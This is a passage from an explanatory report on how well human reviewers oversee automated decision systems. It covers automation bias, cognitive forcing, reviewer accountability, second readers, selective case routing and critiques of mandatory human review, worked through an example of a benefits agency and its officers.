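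EU law has gone further for air passengers. Police units compare passengers' booking data with databases and risk criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a person must individually review every automated match before anyone acts on it, and that the units must document these reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated search had been matched wrongly.

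If five in six matches are false, the chance that ten in a row are all genuine is about one in 60 million, so a reviewer who approved everything would soon stand out. At the benefits agency, by contrast, even an officer who catches 80% of the model's errors will approve all 100 files on almost half of days. The more accurate the system, the more the agency would need a record of what its officers examined, because their decisions alone would show little about whether they paid attention.

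## Measures meant to make reviewers attend and judge independently

An agency that finds its officers approving files without reading them can change the screen design, the incentives, the training, the working hours, the number of people who see each file, or which files are sent for review. Researchers have tested some of these measures repeatedly and others hardly at all.

Many organisations do none of this because they assume that a human check works by itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025):

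- Two concern the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Seven concern people and systems together: that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that supervised decisions aren't automated, that reviewers have real authority, that people and machines work better together, that reviewers have the controls to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight makes up for a faulty system.
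- Three concern the reviewers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to go through a checklist or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. The theory is that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead follow a system based on their general impression of how good it is, so the design has to interrupt that habit.

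*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) became the standard test of this idea with AI advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it.

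| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no difference. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who had the AI without forcing, so forcing may have made people miss some good advice.

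That possible loss matters more at the benefits agency, where the model is wrong in only 1 of 100 cases. If forcing made officers catch 19 more of the month's 100 wrong recommendations but reject another 1% of the 9,900 sound ones, it would remove 19 errors and add 99.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, though these two differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose a design by staff preference might therefore choose a worse one.

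Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to compare people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient alone, so the difference in benefit is less clear than the paper's summary suggests.

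Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

### Doctors and a failing AI

The most direct test of whether judging first protects professionals is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

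The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was then right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before listening. The other half listened, gave their own answer, saw the verdict and could then change their answer.

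With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Given the spread of individual scores, that gap could be chance, so the trial is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

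People's answers before they saw the verdict did not get worse over the four blocks. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is always wrong contradicts every correct answer and agrees with every wrong one. The judge-first group could therefore only have finished the last block below its own unaided score by giving up correct answers. Cognitive forcing made these participants examine the evidence, and they reached the right conclusion, but it did not stop them from then deferring to the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this strong automation bias.

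Participants in the judge-first group became less confident in their unaided answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were as good as before. When the AI kept disagreeing with them, many seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. The 96% figure may have encouraged this, and a hospital that bought such a system would probably quote a similar figure.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

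The laboratory task differed from a clinic in ways that could have made detection harder or easier. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, but they also had no patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked. The AI always declined in the same order within a single session, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the researchers can't tell which of the two produced its results.

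Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, doctors working with the AI fell short of the AI's 90%. In the other three, they beat the AI but did worse than doctors did unaided. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers should also monitor for malfunctions, because these organizations can see shifts across many patients. At the agency, an analyst might notice that the model had suddenly recommended twice as many stops as usual, but an officer reviewing her 100 daily files might not.

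Even if recording a first judgment doesn't improve decisions, it shows how often an officer changes her mind after seeing the recommendation and, with seeded cases, how often she abandons a correct answer. The EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent, partly for this reason.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can expose faulty reasoning only if the fault is visible in it and the reviewer reads it critically. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand, the clinicians chose less accurately.

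*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. It also cites another study in which people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when given no explanation, and least when shown the complete solution.

For the warehouse worker's file, the sentence "Monthly income has risen above the limit" would give the officer little to check. If the screen showed the model's income estimate next to the "January to March" line on the payslip, she could see the problem in seconds. But the designer would need to know that the model handles pay periods poorly, and could not build a similar display for a weakness not yet discovered.

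Confidence scores are a common alternative, and the EDPS recommends them. In the meal experiment, some participants also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Having to answer for accuracy

People are accountable when they expect to explain their decisions to somebody. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that accountability can reduce automation bias. Participants who expected to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only one other published experiment on accountability among people who supervise automation.

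In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Professionals have been harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some professional pilots accountable in a flight simulation had no significant effect, though pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that both students and pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, in which case an employer can't produce the same care by announcing that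 it will hold people accountable. It may also be that most pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter's instruction adds little.

The effect of accountability probably depends on how it is arranged. A 1999 review that Wilkins cites found that it mostly works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. The agency's officers know that their audience is their manager, who ranks them by cases closed and wants a written report for every override, so they are accountable for being slow and for disagreeing.

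To match the successful experiments more closely, the agency could tell its officers that each must explain five randomly chosen decisions a month, approvals as well as overrides, to someone outside the team. Nobody knows how long the effect would last. Wilkins's own experiment, in which 20 people who expected an interview played a cooperative computer game differently from 20 who believed that nobody was collecting data, was a single short session. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference when Beck and colleagues had people check figures that an AI had extracted, so paying officers for accuracy is not an obvious substitute.

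The EDPS also warns against using reviewers as scapegoats. When a reviewer misses an error, it wants organisations to ask why the system and its procedures made the error easy to miss.

### Training, experience and time

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. At the agency, a trainer could hand out ten old files in which the model had mistaken back pay for wages. This is more specific than a warning to be careful. In Skitka's simulator, instruction about particular errors worked better than an order to verify everything.

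Another recommendation is that reviewers have expertise in the field. Expertise helps, but perhaps only when reviewers are very experienced. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reports that in the mammography experiment, moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 81.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. The second figure was only about five points higher than for inexperienced readers and far lower than for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build the readers' trust, much as a good model does in its first months of use.

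Workload limits are meant to give reviewers time to look at each case. The EDPS points out that the time needed depends on the question. A moderator needs less time to confirm that a photo shows someone driving than to decide whether it shows an offence. The EDPS cites Robodebt as a cautionary example. Between 2016 and 2019, this Australian scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

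Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. The doctors who could replay the heart sounds as often as they liked still deferred to a failing AI. The case for short shifts and breaks is stronger, because Mackworth's experiments showed that a half-hour's rest restored people's vigilance.

Rotating officers between tasks during the day is a response to fatigue. The EDPS describes another kind of rotation, proposed by the legal scholar Johann Laux, which limits how long anyone holds a supervisory role so that supervisors don't grow too close to the organisation or its supplier. Laux bases the proposal on political theory about how democracies build distrust into their institutions, not on experiments on reviewers.

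### A second independent reader

If one officer overlooks the back pay, a second may notice it. The EDPS calls using two reviewers the *four-eyes principle* and distinguishes two versions. In the sequential version, the second person checks the first person's decision. In the parallel version, both decide without knowing the other's choice, so neither decision influences the other.

Suppose that each officer catches 80% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 10% of the sound ones, as in earlier examples, and that two officers make their mistakes independently. The result depends on what the agency does when they disagree:

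| Rule | People who wrongly lose payments | Payments that wrongly continue |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 20 | 990 |
| An objection from either officer saves the payment | 4 | 1,881 |
| Only objections from both save the payment | 36 | 99 |

Adding a second reader can therefore reduce either kind of error, but under these simple rules it increases the other. With the same staff, it also leaves each officer only 1.8 minutes per file, so each would probably catch less than 80%.

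Independence is also hard to get. Suppose that 12 of the 20 errors an officer misses involve an abbreviation that nobody in the office recognises, so her colleague misses them too. If their other lapses are unrelated, an objection from either officer now saves 87 of the 100 people instead of 96. Two officers who both see the model's recommendation before they read the file share another cause of error.

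Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, which suggests that the less independent kind of second reader may not reduce them either. Only one member of each pair flew the simulated aircraft, while the other helped watch the gauges and worked through multiplication problems. Both saw the same screen and the same automated instructions. Skitka also cites a 1989 experiment on *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group. People in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

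These studies don't rule out the parallel version, because nobody in the pairs judged independently. But an officer who sees a colleague's signature on the file has another reason to assume someone has already checked it.

### Sending only selected cases

The agency could instead keep its five officers and send them only 1,000 of the month's 10,000 recommendations, which would give them 36 minutes for each file instead of 3.6. The other 9,000 would take effect automatically, and no reviewer would catch any errors in them.

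Suppose that at 3.6 minutes per file, the officers catch 60 of the month's 100 wrong recommendations and mistakenly reject 0.5% of the sound ones. With 36 minutes, they catch 90% of the wrong ones they see and still reject 0.5% of the sound ones. If the selection rule sends them a share *r* of all the wrong recommendations, the total number of errors is

100 × (1 − 0.9r) + 0.005 × (1,000 − 100r).

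The first part counts people who wrongly lose their payments. The second counts payments that wrongly continue.

| Files the officers review | Wrong recommendations among them | People who wrongly lose payments | Payments that wrongly continue | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 10 | 91 | 5 | 96 |
| 1,000 chosen by a weak rule | 30 | 73 | 5 | 78 |
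| 1,000 chosen by a good rule | 80 | 28 | 5 | 33 |

Total errors fall only if the rule sends the officers at least 18 of the 100 wrong recommendations. This is easy to achieve because officers who see fewer sound recommendations also reject fewer by mistake. But the weak rule achieves it while almost doubling the number of people who wrongly lose money.

The rule protects those people better than the full review does only if the share of errors it sends to the officers (r), multiplied by their new catch rate, exceeds their old catch rate. Here 0.9r must exceed 0.6, so the tenth of files that the rule sends must contain at least 67 of the 100 wrong recommendations, almost seven times as many as a random tenth would contain on average.

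Sending reviewers the cases in which the model is least confident works only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. It may treat three months of back pay as an ordinary pay rise and assign high confidence to the conclusion that the warehouse worker no longer qualifies. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over difficult cases. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way for it to do so.

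A rule based on known weaknesses may do better. In the earlier example, 150 files contained a lump sum, and those files accounted for 60 of the model's 100 errors. If the agency sent all 150 and chose the other 850 at random, the officers would receive about 63 wrong recommendations, just short of the 67 they need. Adding another known weakness to the rule might make up the difference. For welfare systems, the EDPS gives the example of alerting a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant has declared.

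The agency also has to know which errors its rule misses. The queue contains 63 errors, which leaves 37 among the other 9,000 files, or about one in 240. An auditor who read 100 of those files a month, chosen at random, would find about five errors a year, so the agency might take years to discover a new kind of error. The EDPS recommends drawing samples that represent different groups of people, checking more where risk is high or confidence is low, and using the findings to correct the system.

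Selective routing would probably help officers stay alert, because about 6% of the recommendations in their queue would be wrong instead of 1%. But it would also make 9,000 decisions a month solely automated, so in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to them.

### Which recommendations have experimental support

The EDPS builds its advice on the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. It then recommends practical measures, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

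| Recommendation | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
| Have reviewers judge before they see the output | Mixed: forcing designs helped with meals, but judging first didn't help with heart sounds |
| Explain the system's decisions | Helps when it makes checking easier; can increase over-reliance |
| Show reviewers the system's failures in training | Some support |
| Give reviewers enough time | Breaks help in vigilance tasks; no general minimum per case |
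| Add a second reviewer | Simulator pairs did no better; parallel review needs a separate test |
| Insert simulated anomalies | Airport data support them as a measure of detection; less is known about office work |
| Protect reviewers who disagree | Indirect: reviewers tend to follow the organisation's interests |
| Limit terms of office and collect feedback from people affected | The EDPS cites arguments, not experiments |

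According to the EDPS, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, some from a system without that design, and some received no advice. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly.

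An officer could therefore read every page, form her own view before seeing the model's output, and still wrongly stop payments because she believes the agency wants them stopped. A second reader from the same office would probably believe the same thing.

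## Arguments for and against requiring human review

Officers who read every file may still decide the way they think the agency wants, and no interface design or shift schedule has reliably made reviewers catch a model's mistakes. Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that lawmakers should therefore stop treating reviewers as the main safeguard.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

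Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. The argument has three steps:

1. The policies rely on people to correct the algorithms that agencies use.
2. People do this poorly.
3. The policies therefore give false assurance, and they legitimise flawed systems that agencies should have fixed or never adopted.

In two of Green's examples, a person's involvement made a doubtful tool acceptable. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, partly because a judge remains free to disagree with them. In Detroit, the police chief said in 2020 that face recognition software alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The department kept using it and had staff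 check the matches.

Some laws don't rely on human review alone. The EU's AI Act, for example, also requires providers to manage risks and achieve appropriate accuracy. Lawmakers may also want a reviewer for reasons other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles for the person, including serving as a backup when the system fails and being someone to hold accountable. A legislature that wants an accountable official may not have overestimated her ability to spot errors, but it should state that accountability is its purpose.

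Evidence that reviewers catch bad predictions is mixed. Staff who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it predicts will reoffend do so. These figures don't prove that staff accept bad predictions, because most of the tool's ratings may be correct predictions of low risk. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as also blaming working conditions, because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

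The best counterexample, which Green acknowledges, is the hotline screeners in Allegheny County, who overrode many wrong scores. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes this to their freedom to consider additional information, and adds that this works better where staff have experience making decisions without an automated system. On this reading, people oversee algorithms poorly under certain conditions, some of which an agency can change.

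### When people and AI together beat both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested the second step on a much larger scale. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the officers do. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The second comparison varied a great deal:

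| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19, which could be chance |
| People alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the last two rows. In recognising birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

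The figures don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The −0.54 figure compares people working with AI to AI alone, in experiments where AI alone did better than people alone. In those same experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.74.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Suppose the final decision always follows the answer when the two agree. The pair then beats the AI only if the person corrects the AI's mistakes more often than she replaces its right answers with wrong ones. It beats the person only if the AI's advice corrects her mistakes more often than it leads her to abandon right answers. In the bird task, people corrected the AI's answer in 17 more cases per 100 than they made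 it wrong, and the AI's advice corrected people in nine more than it misled them. In the hotel-review task, people made four more of the AI's answers wrong than they corrected.

At the benefits agency, the first condition is the inequality given earlier for total errors. Across seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people correct it less. But a person and an AI together could outperform either alone, despite automation bias, if they tended to make different mistakes.

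The 2024 averages may understate how well people can do with AI, because most participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind those averages in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In the typical experiment, participants saw about 30 cases in one session, had no practice, and were not told the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people with AI did slightly better than the better of people alone and AI alone (effect size 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17), although neither figure clearly differs from zero.

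The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, that is a problem for the agency, whose officers get very little of it.

*AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 study of generative AI by the team that produced the 2024 analysis, found a similar average loss in an almost entirely different set of experiments. It also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. At the agency, the model could find the lump sums and an officer could establish what each was for, instead of both answering the same question.

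### What the power to adjust does to uptake

The third step of Green's argument requires both that review be poor and that the promise of review make people readier to accept a system. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the second condition with 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich. They predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and chose almost identical estimates from the two.

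Participants who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose to use the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust the estimate chose the model about 7 percentage points more often. They also felt more confident, but their predictions were slightly worse, off by 18.0 percentiles on average instead of 17.4. They adjusted 64% of the better estimates but 60% of the worst quarter, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones.

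The loss of accuracy is small, and the design made it likely. Participants had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback, so they had little to help them recognise a bad estimate. An officer who has a payslip that the model misread is better able to spot the error. The gain in uptake came from participants choosing between a model and another person's guess, which is very different from a minister deciding whether to buy a benefits system. Still, the option that made people more willing to use the model also made them more confident in slightly less accurate results.

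Green's conclusion could also fail because agencies might adopt the systems anyway. Suppose the law no longer required review, and the benefits agency dismissed its officers but kept the model. All 100 wrong recommendations would take effect each month. If the officers had been catching even 30, those 30 people would be worse off. Removing a weak safeguard helps people only if the agency gives up the model or replaces the officers with something better.

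Green proposes a replacement called *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and show evidence that its planned human review would work. It could proceed only if the justification were approved through democratic review. The benefits agency might first give its officers a month's worth of old files with known outcomes, allow 3.6 minutes per file, and test whether they correct more errors than they add before anybody loses a payment.

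One weakness of a trial is that officers who know they are in one may read more carefully than they will two years later. The approving body can also end up reviewing in name only. A councillor with one evening to read a 200-page justification is in much the same position as the officers. But she would face that decision once per system, not 100 times a day, so it would be much easier to give her enough time.

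### The moral crumple zone

Keeping human reviewers also gives an agency someone to blame when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for such a failure despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

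In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and over a third of its core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the reactor vessel, and the operators relied on a misleading reading, though early news coverage blamed human error.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

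Suppose the agency gives an officer four seconds per case, and she approves the recommendation to stop the warehouse worker's payment. She couldn't have read the file in that time, and whoever set the pace should have known it. If the agency blames her, she becomes its "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls this kind of process *quasi-automation*, because the person only rubber-stamps the machine's decision.

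Another officer has an hour to review the same file. She can open the payslip with one click and override the decision without penalty, but she spends the hour on her phone and approves it. She deserves blame because she had control and didn't use it, and Jovchevski and colleagues would call her negligent. The agency may also deserve some blame if it never checked whether officers were reading the files.

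Uber's safety driver falls between these two officers. In March 2018, one of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The driver was looking down until just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors never charged the company. She could have watched the road, but her job was to watch for something that rarely happened, which people do badly after half an hour.

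Records of workload and time per case can protect a reviewer as well as expose her, because they would let an investigator distinguish an officer who had four seconds to review a case from one who had an hour.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Many people would want a person to decide whether the warehouse worker keeps his payment, even if the model made fewer mistakes than any officer and human review only added more.

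One reason is *dignity*. On this view, the state owes him the attention of someone who can grasp what losing the money would mean to him. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms aren't ready, and may never be, to handle the emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. They add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted. An officer who clicks without reading gives him no such attention, and if his letter says that an officer considered his case, the agency has also misled him. But paying him correctly is a form of respect too, and he might feel better treated by a machine that does so than by a sympathetic officer who doesn't.

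A person affected by a decision may also want to contest it. To do so, they need to know the reasons, be able to answer them, and reach someone who can change the result. That review can happen after the decision, as it did when an outside reviewer found Nick van Terheyden's blood test justified. A nominal review beforehand doesn't help them contest the decision, and it can deprive them of the safeguards that the law attaches to fully automated decisions.

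Someone who answers for a decision has to be able to explain it. An officer needs to have read the file to explain why she stopped a payment; otherwise she can only repeat the model's output. The worker then learns from her signature who stopped the payment but not why, and the officer may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little control over. The head of the agency could answer for the decision without an officer's review if she understood the system well enough to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

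Another reason to require human review is that a reviewer can use *discretion* in unusual cases, such as the payslip that included back pay. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

Discretion can also justify departing from a correct recommendation. Suppose a woman exceeds the income limit by €10 because she covered a sick colleague's shift, and the law lets officers continue payments in cases of hardship. Only an officer who reads her file can use that power. The drawback of discretion is that two officers may treat similar people differently, or favour those they find sympathetic.

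A nominal review might serve as a backup, one of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list. If a fault made the model recommend stopping a million payments, even officers who never open a file might notice the size of the queue, and no payment would stop until they approved the recommendation. An automatic alarm based on the number of recommendations would serve the same purpose for less money.

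### Colleagues, developers and the person affected

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends less on a reviewer's relationship with the system than on three kinds of relationships among people: those among the professionals who use the system, those between these professionals and its developers, and those between the professionals and the people their decisions affect. The argument draws on research that treats expertise as developing through interaction rather than belonging to one person.

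An officer who doesn't recognise the abbreviation for back pay can ask a colleague. Banks expects officers to ask such questions less often when they use AI systems, because a precise score or fluent text gives an impression of certainty. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did. That study doesn't show that officials consult one another less, so the prediction still needs to be tested.

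Contact with developers could achieve more than any single override. If officers report that the model mishandles lump sums, the developers can fix the fault for every recipient. But officers who discuss their cases with each other may come to make the same mistakes, so the agency can't count two of them as independent readers. Banks wants professionals to maintain these relationships even when they bring conflict, and officers who are used to disagreeing would probably lose less of their independence.

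In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system, and asks whether the person subject to the decision "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" it. The paper is mainly about life choices, such as careers, where an AI's rankings can make some futures seem realistic and hide others. The question also applies to benefits, as in the case of the warehouse worker, who knew from the start that the money was back pay.

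Ji also criticises research on *recourse*, which studies what a person could change to get a different result, because it usually takes the system's target for granted. A letter might tell the warehouse worker that he would qualify if his monthly income were lower, which is useless to him because it already is. He needs to be able to tell the agency that it measured the wrong thing.

The agency could send the recipient the model's estimate of his income ten days before stopping his payment and ask whether it is right. He has more reason than any officer to check it carefully, and one phone call might settle the case. But this moves work onto people who may be ill, busy or afraid of official letters, and Ji stresses that disadvantaged people are the least able to bear the harm when such a process fails them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 40 of the 100 people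 whose income the model gets wrong each month replied to the agency, the other 60 would still depend on an officer reading their files.
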